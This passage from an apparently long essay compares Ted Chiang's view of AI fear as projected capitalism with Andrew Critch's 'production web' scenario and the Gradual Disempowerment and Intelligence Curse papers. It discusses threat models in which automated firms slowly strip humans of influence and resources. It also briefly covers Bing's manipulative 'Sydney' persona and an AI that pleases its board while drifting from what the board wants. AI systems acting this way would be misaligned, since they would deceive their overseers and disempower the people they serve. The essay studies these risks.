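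Another reader, Morgan, answered that this is a limit on paperclips, and asked what limits profit. Once a company has sold people all the strawberries they want, it can start selling raspberries or mortgages. Somebody else replied that competition from other companies limits profit. That's the usual answer in economics and a fair one, but it is weakest when a company has already destroyed its competitors, which is the case that worried Chiang.

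### What a likeness can prove

Alexander accepted the comparison in his reply of 15 January 2018, because he saw both companies and future AIs as optimizers without human motives. But he objected to using the comparison as a reason to dismiss the danger from AI.

If companies really do pursue a goal regardless of what people value, an AI might do so too. Digitopoly had noticed the same problem from the other side. Someone who thinks the power of companies misled the technologists should show that this power is an illusion, but Chiang spends the rest of the essay arguing that it's real.

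Alexander also disliked the diagnosis of projection. As a psychiatrist, he was wary of telling patients that they were attributing their own faults to others. He wrote that when a woman says her husband hates their children, an amateur therapist may decide that she is the one who hates them, and then be shocked to learn that the husband is abusing them. He made up other diagnoses to show how easy they are to invent. In one, Einstein imagined stars that suck in everything around them because star physicists suck resources away from the humanities, even though black holes do exist.

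His third objection was that the worry didn't start in Silicon Valley. He traced it to Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and to Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago at the time. The philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking had endorsed it before the tycoons did. If so, tycoons' habits can't explain where the idea came from, though they might explain why it appealed to them.

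In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (Center for Digital Humanities, 2025), an interview at Princeton, Chiang traces the idea that machines will overtake human intelligence to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge greatly influenced the Extropians, futurists of the 1990s, who in turn influenced AI research in the following decade. Yudkowsky, who wrote to the Extropians' mailing list, fits this account. Many Extropians were also enthusiastic about free markets, so Chiang's portrait of the fearful technologist might suit them better than it suits Musk. However, few of them had monopolies, so they lacked that reason for guilt.

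Parts of the idea are much older. Another reader of Slate Star Codex compared the paperclip maximizer to the sorcerer's apprentice. In a second-century version of that story by Lucian, a man enchants a pestle to fetch water and then can't make it stop. Lucian wrote long before there were venture capitalists, so he can't have been projecting their habits. But as another commenter pointed out, the sorcerer's broom isn't dangerous because it is clever, so the technologists added that part.

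A later essay, O'Reilly's *Strawberry Fields Forever*, agrees with Chiang and makes the broader argument that our fears of AI are really fears that it will act as badly as people have. O'Reilly was once driving through Silicon Valley when a friend pointed to where his father had grown strawberries. The father lost the farm when the American government interned him during the Second World War because he was Japanese. A property investor ended up with the land, and it became a parking lot. People did all of this harm without AI. But the state interned the father before the investor got his farm, so capitalism is only part of the explanation.

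None of Alexander's objections shows that the danger is real, and some of his readers complained about this. One of them, Sniffnoy, said the claim in Chiang's essay that most needed an answer was that a superintelligence could take almost any form with equal justification. Another reader answered that a powerful enough mind that cared only about proving theorems would rebuild the atoms of other people's bodies into more brain for itself. Readers also argued that even an AI mathematician that stayed in its laboratory would do nothing to stop somebody else's AI from taking over, and that if every form were equally likely, we would have little reason to expect a safe one.

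### What Chiang's defenders said

Several readers thought Alexander had missed Chiang's point. One, komponisto, said Chiang was arguing that capitalism is dangerous for the kinds of reasons that tech billionaires think AI is dangerous. Someone who accepts that argument can still fear AI too. Another reader called Alexander's post pedantic, since Chiang was a fiction writer using a metaphor to criticise capitalism. Journalists had read the essay in much the same way. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) presented it as a warning about predatory capitalism and barely discussed whether AI was dangerous.

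The text doesn't fully support this. Chiang writes that the doomsayers' fears are probably genuine but that this "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat". He also says that recent advances didn't make him worry about a superintelligent AI waking up. A reader called Mellow Irony noticed how much Chiang relies on words like "doomsayers" and "fearmongering", and thought they weakened his case. If an out-of-control AI is a silly thing to worry about, and capitalism is like one, a hostile reader could conclude that worrying about capitalism is silly too.

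Chiang made both a case against companies and a claim that fear of AI is projection, and his defenders rescue the first by giving up the second. The case against companies doesn't depend on the claim about projection, because the Uber drivers owed the same money whatever Musk believed about a strawberry-picking AI.

One defender, yodelyak, went further and treated capitalism as part of the danger from AI, perhaps the main part, because the companies most likely to build a very powerful AI may give it their own priorities. On this view, making companies more decent is one way to make AI safer. Chiang could have made this argument in 2017, but he would have had to take the strawberry AI more seriously.

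### Understanding without caring

Chiang's argument about AI also depends on insight, a term he takes from psychology, where it describes, for example, a mentally ill person's awareness of being ill. He uses it for the ability to notice patterns in one's own behaviour, and thinks it would be the best test of whether a machine thinks at a human level. He found it odd that the AIs in these scenarios could solve problems no human could, yet couldn't ask whether their current course was a good idea, as most adults have done.

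An AI clever enough to defeat civilisation would surely know that people objected to its strawberry fields, because it would have to plan around those people, but it needn't care about their objections. *Wouldn't a superintelligence be smart enough to avoid misunderstanding our instructions?*, an introductory page on AI safety, describes a hypothetical AI told to eradicate cancer. It could succeed by killing everything that might ever develop cancer, and it might do so knowing that its makers meant something else.

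People do something similar. Natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to have more surviving children, but people don't give up contraceptives when they learn this. Understanding where our desires came from gives us no particular wish to serve the process that produced them.

Chiang compares insight to a wake-up call from a friend or therapist. But the wake-up calls that work usually appeal to something the person already wants. A drinker who realises that he is frightening his children may stop because he loves them. The strawberry AI has no comparable desire. If it questioned its plan, it would only consider whether another plan would produce more strawberries.

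Chiang's account of companies suggests the same thing. If capitalism doesn't reward managers for using their insight, they may fully understand what their company is doing and carry on anyway. In that case the company lacks a reason to act on what its managers know, and an AI could lack one too.

A philosopher might defend Chiang by arguing that anybody who fully understood why destroying civilisation was wrong would be moved to stop. Immanuel Kant held something similar, that reason alone could oblige us. David Hume disagreed, and wrote in 1739 that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Philosophers haven't settled the matter, so it would be unwise to rely on this argument when civilisation is at risk.

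Today's language models look more like what Chiang expected. They can explain why the strawberry plan is monstrous, and they usually carry out a request as the person meant it. But this good behaviour depends heavily on developers training them to be helpful as well as to predict text, so we can't assume it would follow from understanding alone.

Chiang mentions AlphaGo Zero, which became the world's best Go player within days by playing against itself. He thinks the danger is far off because the program's methods wouldn't help a robot scramble eggs in somebody's kitchen. But AlphaGo Zero also shows that a machine can pursue a goal better than any human without being able to question whether the goal is worthwhile.

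### From likeness to tool

In 2021, Chiang made a more direct argument about AI in a *New Yorker* article, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", which disputes the idea that programs could design ever better versions of themselves. Olsen reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* that Chiang thinks this idea becomes less plausible the more closely we examine its assumptions. The 2017 essay needed this kind of argument, which is about what machines can do, not the character of billionaires.

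He also restated the connection with capitalism. *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism* quotes him telling the journalist Ezra Klein that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use technology against us. This is much more convincing than the claim about projection. A cashier who dreads the self-service till is mainly afraid of losing her wages, and might welcome the machine if she could keep them. Chiang's explanation doesn't cover Yudkowsky's fear, though. A government racing a rival could build the strawberry AI, and it would be no safer than one built by a company.

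In 2023 Chiang published another *New Yorker* essay, "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?" He argued that AI could help executives dismiss workers as management consultants like McKinsey do, by recommending the dismissals and taking some of the blame. The disaster he now feared was companies equipped with AI ruining the environment and the working class for the sake of their shareholders, rather than an AI turning the planet into paperclips. TIME's profile *Ted Chiang* summarises his warning that without structural economic change, AI would increase inequality and weaken workers. He told the magazine that a computer making itself superintelligent was a really interesting story idea, but that hearing people discuss it as a real prospect was jarring.

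In 2017 Chiang wrote about an imagined AI that resembled a company, but in 2023 he wrote about real AI working for companies. The later argument doesn't depend on anyone projecting a company's behaviour onto AI, and it is close to what yodelyak had said in Chiang's defence.

Chiang took this further in *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, a conversation with Crockett (2025). He dislikes the phrase "the alignment problem" because he isn't sure it refers to anything new. He says large corporations behave much worse than most of the people who work for them, and solving a maths problem won't fix that. He imagines an AI that is better than people at accomplishing tasks and does exactly what its owner asks, and he wouldn't want the oil company ExxonMobil to have it. He also imagines an AI that does what is best for the world even when people tell it to do something else, and he can't see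 ExxonMobil, or any corporation, buying it.

The obedient AI is a serious problem for anyone who thinks it would be enough to make AI follow instructions. But the choice isn't as stark as Chiang makes it. Developers already sell AI systems that refuse some requests, and companies buy them because they are useful for everything else. Governments could also require such limits, as they require brakes on lorries whose owners might rather save the money. And if nobody knew how to make an AI do what its owner asked, ExxonMobil's machine might be even more dangerous.

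At Princeton, Chiang said that capitalism's goal is to turn the whole world into a widget factory, and that AI is a powerful tool for doing it. Much of his recent public work has been about art, including a conversation on authorship described on TU Dresden's page *Ted Chiang in conversation with Andrew Erickson* (2026).

### Who has to change, and who is still buying

The 2017 essay ends with a call for companies to recognise the consequences of their behaviour. Chiang asks them to rethink how they practise capitalism, not to abandon it completely. By his own account of capitalism, this is unlikely to work. A Digitopoly reader made the point that a monopolist who chooses to become a philanthropist will be replaced.

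Suppose two social networks each earn $50 a year per user from targeted advertising. After a moment of insight, one stops tracking people and earns $30 per user. Its rival now has $20 more per user to spend on attracting customers, and gradually takes over the market. If a law forbids both from tracking people, neither falls behind.

Regulation therefore fits Chiang's argument better than the wake-up call does, and much of his essay points towards it. He blames the technology industry's axiom that governments have no jurisdiction over the internet, an idea he traces to a 1996 manifesto by John Perry Barlow. He complains that designing a friendly AI is more fun to think about than regulating an industry, just as planning for a zombie apocalypse is more fun than dealing with global warming. In his later writing he calls for changes to the economy itself, and he told Crockett that he doesn't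 expect capitalism to solve the problems it creates.

All these remedies depend on people still having some power over companies, as voters, workers or customers, and in Chiang's examples they do. Even the monopoly he fears is a share of what people buy, so a startup that wiped out its customers along with its competitors would have no market left. In the 2023 essay, the gains from automation go to shareholders' bank accounts, so there are still people to spend them.

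## Andrew Critch's production web compared with the ascended economy

Chiang's remedies needed voters, workers or customers who still had some influence over companies. In a story by Andrew Critch, people lose that influence while their lives are improving, and automated companies cause human extinction although no company, person or AI intends this. Critch, a mathematician and former algorithmic stock trader, published the story on LessWrong on 31 March 2021 as *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" refers to a world with several powerful parties and nobody in overall charge.

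### How the web forms

In Critch's scenario, AI researchers publish an algorithm that can use language and plan. Rival firms turn it into "management assistants", which analyze a company's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct staff without their involvement. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind, and in nearly every industry software takes over management, sometimes including the chief executive's job.

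Automated companies also bargain faster. If a builder's purchasing program asks two steel merchants for a price, and one merchant's program answers in a second and fixes the delivery date while the other's sales manager calls back later that day, the first will get most of the orders. Trade therefore grows among automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities, and new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything if they have materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers. Critch calls these firms a "production web" because together they can operate without input from outside companies. One of them writes software that does engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, programs and robots have replaced nearly all the workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

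The companies in Critch's production web sell people a wealth of goods at very low prices. Regulators want to know how, but they have no paper trail to audit, because the companies found banks too slow and now pay one another in digital currencies. Antitrust law doesn't help regulators either, because it depends on harm to consumers, who are clearly not worse off. Even the companies' own board members can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity".

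By the time people are certain that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and supply most of what people live on. The companies no longer need to keep anybody happy, so they make less and less for people and gradually use up things that humans need and machines don't. Critch lists farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen. The first two are believable, but oxygen would take far longer to use up, since burning all the known reserves of coal, oil and gas would consume less than 1% of it.

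### Competition as a walk to a restaurant

Critch retells the story with different details, but people die out in every version. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how society benefits. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or lose importance.

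Critch calls a tendency like this a robust agent-agnostic process, and explains the term with a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people lead at different moments, and the group gets there whoever is in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, said that someone explaining a market outcome should ask whether there are monopolies, unions or captured regulators, and worry less about what a particular firm did.

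The process driving the production web is competitive pressure to produce, which rewards faster production whichever job is automated first and whichever company leads. Critch warns against treating such a process as an agent, so he does not need to show that capital has a goal, which Land had trouble doing. Fixing or closing one company may achieve little, because another will take its place. He would therefore try to weaken the pressure, as well as make each AI care more about human survival.

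One LessWrong reviewer, who told every researcher he mentored to study Critch's post, doubted an assumption behind nearly all its stories. Critch assumes that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, but companies with a strong market position can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers sometimes rebel. This weakens the production web story but doesn't refute it, since the web needs only enough competitive industries to supply one another. A second reviewer called the post a distraction because he thought the biggest dangers come from agents with goals of their own.

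### Earlier and later versions

A year earlier, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch and the computer scientist David Krueger had described the same danger under the heading of economic displacement. Idealists might set up autonomous corporations to make finance or manufacturing more transparent, and such corporations might later move into mining, oil drilling and forestry. If some combination of them could sustain and expand an economy without people, Critch and Krueger wrote, humanity would lose its "trade leverage". They thought the threat to human survival came from the side effects, such as waste and resource consumption, of an economy that nobody could stop and for which no one in particular was responsible. They didn't consider an economy dominated by machine buyers a threat in itself.

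Critch then included the story in a classification of risks written with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts the ways AI could harm a whole society into six types according to who is responsible and what they intended. The production web belongs to the first type, in which responsibility is so spread out that nobody is accountable. The paper's real-world example of this type is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many firms interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the value of the American stock market in minutes. People were able to reverse the damage because they still ran the exchanges.

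In the 2021 story, each company's objective was roughly to maximize production in its sector. Critch and Russell's 2023 version replaced this with a blend of profitability, size, market share and social status, which the software had learned by imitating human executives. The new objective is easier to believe because companies already pursue something like it. The ending also became less certain. Humanity faces a choice about when and how to shut the production web down by force, and in the best case survives decades of hardship and possibly famine.

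### Point by point

| | Ascended economy | Production web |
|---|---|---|
| **What starts the drift** | Companies replace people to raise profits; a loop without customers forms only by accident | Companies automate to keep up with rivals, then prefer automated partners |
| **Buyers** | Vanish from the battery story with no cause given | Enjoy cheap goods until the web stops needing their goodwill |
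| **Owners** | Probably remain as stockholders of last resort | Boards remain but lose control |
| **Who is at fault** | Companies with badly specified goals | No single company or AI |
| **How people lose** | A company may destroy them for profit, or they may live well on their shares | Machines exhaust land, water and other necessities |
| **What could stop it** | Giving companies the right goals | Better-aligned AI, weaker competition and coordinated regulation |

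Critch improves most clearly on Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay by explaining how a closed production loop could form without anyone wanting one. Each company prefers suppliers that answer quickly, and the loop is a by-product of their ordinary purchasing. Alexander had reasoned that nobody would pay for such a loop because nobody wants one.

But speed explains only why automated firms would buy their inputs from one another, not why they would stop selling to households, which a closed loop also requires. A family ordering a refrigerator from a website doesn't slow the seller down, and its money is worth as much as another firm's.

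In Critch's 2021 story, workers who lose their jobs live on retirement packages, whereas the battery story doesn't explain where customers get their money. The packages would support only one generation, since people born after the last layoffs would never receive one. Unless those people inherit shares or the state pays them an income, the web's human customers would gradually run out of money.

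In the fastest version of the story, companies want public approval from people instead of revenue. A firm called CoinMart releases software that lets anyone create DAOs, the blockchain organisations that Alexander wrote about, to broker business deals. Five exist by day 30, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. A DAO that has grown rich on the stock market then builds free houses, 10,000 a day at first and 100,000 a day by the end of the year, and homeowners who might object to falling house prices get free cars and yachts. Other DAOs subsidise the project because it improves their reputation.

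This makes the loss of customers easier to explain, because an economy that supplies people to keep them quiet can stop once they no longer threaten it, regardless of lost sales. In the second year, three DAOs start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its materials run out. If each lasted a single day, one factory would have nearly ten million descendants on the tenth day. Dick's autofac ends in much the same way, though public opinion never influenced what it did.

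Alexander and Critch differ most over what causes the danger. Alexander's worst cases involve a company that follows its goal too literally, so solving alignment would remove most of the dangers in his essay. Critch thinks a political problem would remain even if each AI did more or less what its owner asked.

Neither Critch nor Alexander thinks regulation would be easy. Critch's companies, unlike Alexander's ride-hailing program, have mines and factories that inspectors could find, but governments compete to host them. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, an August 2025 retelling of Critch's scenario, several governments require human oversight of major business decisions. Others promptly offer tax breaks, because an automated company brings in a great deal of revenue and needs no schools or hospitals for its staff.

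This is a realistic picture of how countries treat mobile businesses, but a less realistic one of mining. A copper deposit can't move to a friendlier country as a factory can, so a few governments with the right minerals would have more bargaining power than they do in the story. Critch and Russell point to food and drugs as a field where regulation works. The US Food and Drug Administration uses testing and record-keeping to protect people from harm that no individual would notice, such as the damage from a little lead in each meal. They noted in 2023 that the United States had no comparable body for algorithms.

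### Would aligned AIs let it happen?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already described a slow catastrophe in "What failure looks like" (2019). As quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he argues that machine learning improves our ability to "get what we can measure", which may gradually diverge from what we want. Training can also produce patterns that act to expand their own influence, until they dominate a system and it suddenly breaks down. Critch's title seems to echo Christiano's, and both stories feature software that looks helpful for years. Christiano blames what the systems have learned to pursue, while Critch mainly blames competition between their owners.

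In the discussion under the 2021 post, Christiano pressed this difference by asking why a company would try to maximize production if its AI served its shareholders. He argued that a faithful AI would automate the business, join the same trading network and produce just as efficiently, but would hand over the proceeds at the end. He also questioned the famine, since the machines in the story still build factories and generate electricity, and an AI that cared about people could put the same effort into food and water. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, made the same objection, that the AIs in the story weren't aligned with their owners.

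Critch replied with a scenario in which an automated chief executive meets its board regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without the meetings. The AI, which obeys its instructions throughout, warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board answers that "done is better than perfect". Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none can arrange a truce.

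Christiano didn't accept that this AI was aligned. He saw an assistant that keeps its employer content with each decision, while drifting ever further from what the employer wants, as a central example of the failure that alignment research exists to prevent. Another reader suggested that the disagreement depended on how much time and effort the meetings took. If a few people could do a check in a couple of days, a company that skipped it would have an AI that was only slightly off course. If each check took a significant share of the human time and effort that had gone into training the system, Christiano's description was more convincing.

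Critch preferred to place alignment on a scale, and objected to treating it as something an AI either has or lacks. He pointed out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, while 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Alexander's drift through layers follows the same reasoning with far fewer steps, and both depend on nobody correcting the errors.

The two also disagreed about how much competition punishes kindness. Christiano imagined a world that reinvests 99% of its income and an owner who reinvests only 95%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he wrote, this owner's share will have fallen by about half. On the simplest assumption, that wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income reinvested, the loss is even smaller:

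10,000^(−0.04 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 0.69.

The owner keeps about 69% of the original share and is nearly 7,000 times richer. But few people save 95% of their income. If human owners reinvested 40%, by the same calculation they would keep about 0.4% of their original share, though they would still be about 41 times richer.

These figures support Christiano on living standards and Critch on influence. People with 0.4% of their former share could live very well as long as somebody protected their property. Christiano thought that if competition hurt people, the most obvious ways would be through insecure property or war, and he wanted to discuss what treaties might prevent that.

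Critch answered that even if two countries both want to preserve human values, a business culture that cares only about efficiency could grow up in one of them and spread, because the easiest way for anyone else to gain influence would be to invest in it or imitate it. He thought its members would also cooperate better, since they all want the same simple thing. Christiano applied this to American and Chinese widget makers. He argued that an American firm that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would lose money, so competition would eliminate it. Critch replied that firms could still strike deals that benefited both sides, such as lower prices for each other. Christiano's argument is stronger, because the competition that is supposed to strip companies of concern for people would also strip them of generosity to one another.

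Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, thought Critch had underrated governments. He put the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at over $40 trillion of a $130 trillion world economy, and China at over $14 trillion, and argued that a handful of powers could therefore force a slowdown. Governments already regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would also know that they would die too. Critch put the chance that a race to the bottom between cultures would end in extinction this century at 10% or more, and gave at most about 3% to a takeover by a single party. Shulman conceded that America and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but thought they probably wouldn't.

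Critch and Christiano were also arguing about what new researchers should study. Critch wanted some of them to work on bargaining and cooperation between AI systems, because he thought technology companies already had good reason to make their products do what customers want. Christiano found this reasoning hard to reconcile with a story in which companies adopt AI that serves them badly because it is more capable. Critch answered that companies need reliability only up to a threshold. They will wait until a system is reliable enough to give its owner an advantage, but that may be well short of safe for everyone.

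I think Christiano's objection succeeds against the story as it stood in 2021. If companies stop paying their shareholders and then let them starve, their AI isn't serving those shareholders. But an AI that served its shareholders perfectly would still owe nothing to people without shares, who could lose their farmland to a company whose owners had plenty to eat. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, thought the story was plausible only if people failed both to align the AIs and to coordinate with each other.

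### What Critch took from others

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch lists earlier work that he admired and credits Alexander with coining "ascended economy" for a self-contained network of companies that operates without humans and gradually comes to disregard our values. This description fits Critch's web better than Alexander's drifting economy. Critch also lists Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), an essay on systems that everybody hates and nobody can leave, because the production web had reminded several of his colleagues of it.

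The acknowledgement doesn't show that the production web came from Alexander. When Critch and Krueger described the self-sustaining machine economy in 2020, they cited a 1951 lecture by Alan Turing for the claim that it would be unstoppable. A reader commenting on the 2021 post pointed to a related 2015 article by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, which argued that competition would push companies and armies to hand more and more control to AI.

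The production web's similarity to Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" is a coincidence. When a commenter pointed it out, Critch replied that he had read hardly any science fiction, then added a mention of Dick to the post. He doesn't mention Land, Stross or Chiang in the post. If Land influenced him, it was probably through Alexander.

### Forecasts and doubts since 2024

By October 2024 Critch had become much more pessimistic. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he gave a 50% chance that, after somebody develops AGI, people would gradually cede the Earth to AI and so die out from pollution, resource depletion, war or all three. He called this "industrial dehumanization". He thought it would probably happen as companies automated enough industries to sustain an economy without humans, and he expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. *Gradual Disempowerment*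 quotes him as putting 40 percentage points of the 50% risk between 2030 and 2040, but another copy of the post gives 44, which would raise the total to 55%.

Critch later saw two ways such an economy could arise. People might lose control of AI, or they might willingly give up the world because they want AI to succeed humanity. The second way, which Land would approve of, hardly appeared in Critch's 2021 story, whose characters were mostly well-meaning board members.

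A commenter on the healthtech post doubted that industry would be what killed everyone. They argued that technology powerful enough to cause extinction within a decade would probably offer much quicker ways to do it, and that somebody would use one, on purpose or by accident, long before the factories had exhausted the water. This is a good objection to the timeline, but a weaker one to the slow version of the story, which doesn't require anyone to attack.

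The same commenter couldn't see how encouraging "human-specific industries" was supposed to work. The idea is that some businesses, such as health care, need people because their work is caring for them. Even a highly automated hospital company loses its market if its patients die, so it has a reason to lobby for clean water. But patients still have to pay for their care or find someone who will, and a growing machine economy could easily outspend the hospitals.

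Writers on LessWrong were still linking to Critch's 2021 post in 2026. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites both Alexander's essay and Critch's papers, but leaves out a part of both men's darkest endings, in which a company or web of companies turns against the people it used to serve.

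## Gradual disempowerment and the human place in the economy

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues argue that people could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. This could happen even if AI improves steadily and each system does roughly what its owner asks. One of the four, David Krueger, had written with Critch in 2020 about an economy that machines could sustain without people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) also presented a shorter, peer-reviewed version, *Position*, at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning.

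### Why the economy serves people now

Kulveit and his colleagues think people influence the economy mostly through ordinary work and spending, and less through strikes and boycotts. A woman can buy a coffee on her way to the office because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and she can pay for it because somebody finds her own work useful. The researchers think the modern economy gives people much of what they want largely because it depends on their work and spending.

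They support this with two American figures. Household spending is around 70% of gross domestic product, and labour's share has stayed at about 60% for over a century. The second figure is less certain. The data series they cite begins in 1950, so it doesn't cover a full century. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a study of how rapid AI adoption could strain the economy, uses a different measure, which shows labour's share down about 19% from its 1960 peak. A fall of that size would take a share of 65% down to about 53%. This measure covers only businesses outside farming and excludes the government, so the two aren't directly comparable.

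Over the same six decades, household spending rose from about 61% of American GDP to about 68%. People kept buying as labour's share fell by a fifth, because they also live on dividends, pensions and benefits. This counts against an argument that treats wages as the main reason people have money to spend. But a fall of a fifth is a weak guide to what would happen if labour's share fell to almost nothing.

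### Losing the wage, then the customer

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to decide which calculation to do. Kulveit and his colleagues think AI could take over that judgement too, along with every other kind of mental work that displaced workers might move to.

Firms would have good reasons to replace people with AI. A translator needs years of training, while a company can copy a trained AI for the price of the computing power. Employers also have to pay a minimum wage and social security contributions for people but not for software. Expectations could speed up the change even before AI translates well. A student who thinks AI will soon translate better than she can has less reason to learn Japanese, and an agency has less reason to train her. Ten years later there are fewer good translators,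 so clients need the AI more.

People might not be able to tell from wage trends that a collapse is coming. A chart in *Gradual Disempowerment*, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, shows wages rising for a while and then collapsing before machines have taken over every task. Wages rise at first because cheap machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable, and they collapse later because too many workers compete for too few tasks.

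Lost wages would also give the suburban mother in Alexander's battery story a reason to stop buying cars.

"Gradual Disempowerment" describes two ways this could end. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on shares or a basic income, but their part of the economy shrinks and they have little say in decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a country that looks rich, because machines have outbid them for land and energy. Food might be unaffordable even though virtual entertainment cost almost nothing.

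"Gradual Disempowerment" says much less about who buys things once people mostly don't. It suggests that almost all economic activity might go into building huge computing facilities and running calculations for goals no human cares about. Von Neumann's model showed that such an economy could sustain itself under the right conditions, but somebody has to own the machines and place the orders. The paper suggests that AI systems might come to command a growing share of resources and that some may "effectively own themselves", but it doesn't explain how.

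*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a story in which robots become the main consumers as well as the main producers. In 2030, they join the workforce as legal persons, promising to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. Soon stock market indices follow industries in which robots serve robots, and human voters are a minority. This scenario depends on legislators deciding to give robots the right to own property and vote, which market competition doesn't require.

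Machines could also misspend people's money without having any of their own. If an AI assistant chooses a family's groceries, insurance and holidays, the national accounts still record a household purchase, as they would have when Pohl's robots wore out the shoes. The family might be very happy with this, but if the assistant favours whatever its maker profits from, household spending will reflect less and less of what the household wants.

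### Debts to Alexander, Land and Stross

*Gradual Disempowerment* cites Alexander's "Ascended Economy?" and Hanson's *The Age of Em*, but nothing by Land, Stross or Chiang. It cites Alexander's essay once for groups of automated companies that form self-sufficient sectors, and once for AI systems that own themselves. The second citation somewhat overstates Alexander's position, since he thought humans would probably remain the stockholders of last resort.

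If Land influenced Kulveit and his colleagues, it was probably through Alexander, as may also have happened with Critch. But their argument closely resembles his. They warn that once machines replace people, institutions' incentives for growth will no longer depend on human flourishing. Land had described the same dependence from capital's side when he called mankind its temporary host. Their argument assumes only that firms and governments each follow their own incentives, without Land's invasion from the future or a goal for capital. They also regard the outcome he looked forward to as a catastrophe.

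"Gradual Disempowerment" also discusses regulatory capture, as Stross did. It describes how tobacco companies spent decades and a great deal of money influencing both the law and public attitudes, and it predicts that regulation will lag behind AI. On corporations, it cites a 2021 paper by Dominic Leggett that comes very close to Stross's Leipzig talk. Leggett describes corporations as machines that enforce "a singleness of purpose" and says that where the law is weak, they can be legally obliged to harm people for their shareholders' benefit.

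### Culture and the state

Kulveit and his colleagues give culture more weight than any of the earlier writers did. They treat ideas as things that spread and compete, a little like genes. Until now, ideas have needed people to carry them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could carry a belief even if no people survived to hold it.

Their example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. They admit that Sydney did little harm, but it does show a pattern spreading partly because machines reproduce it easily. People posted their conversations with Sydney, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, now slip into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting.

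Governments, too, have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. A ruler has to allow for the possibility that soldiers drawn from the population may refuse to fire on it, whereas an automated army would probably obey. *Gradual Disempowerment* also raises the concern that AI could draft and interpret laws until citizens can't follow them without AI.

Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. A company that saves on wages has more money for lobbying and advertising, which can bring looser rules and a friendlier public, and these can lead to more savings. Remedies can also cause trouble. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everybody a basic income, people can eat, but they lose much of their leverage over the government, which no longer depends on their taxes and now provides their only income. Kulveit and his colleagues call this shifting the burden, and it's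 the best argument in the paper.

Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups might use AI to seize power, discussed the argument at length in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. In the exchange that followed, he asked why the economy, culture and the state, which start out fairly good, wouldn't keep one another that way. The answer in *Gradual Disempowerment* is that each faces its own pressure to replace people. Firms want lower costs, governments fear their rivals, and lonely people like patient AI companions. These pressures all favor replacing people, but nobody has shown that they are stronger than the pressures against it.

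*Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first because culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. Its evidence is the claim that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and swung elections, which researchers dispute. In experiments during the 2020 American election, changing what some Facebook and Instagram users saw for three months had little effect on their political attitudes.

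### Why anyone in power would invest in people

*The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) starts with the people in power. Its name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. A ruler who can sell oil has less need of an educated population to tax. Drago and Laine fear that AI will reduce every government's and company's need for people, as oil did for some governments.

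*Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, discusses "pyramid replacement", in which firms replace their most junior staff with AI and then work upwards. Alexander's company lost its inventor first, but it too ended without a human chief executive. Drago has put the chance of AGI within twenty years at over 90%, and expects the outcome to be fixed one to five years after it becomes widely available. *The Intelligence Curse* proposes, among other remedies, making institutions more democratic as AI grows more powerful.

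In Drago and Laine's version, capital owners and officials keep their power and no longer need everybody else, whereas Kulveit and his colleagues think that even presidents and chief executives could lose control. Drago and Laine therefore need to prove less.

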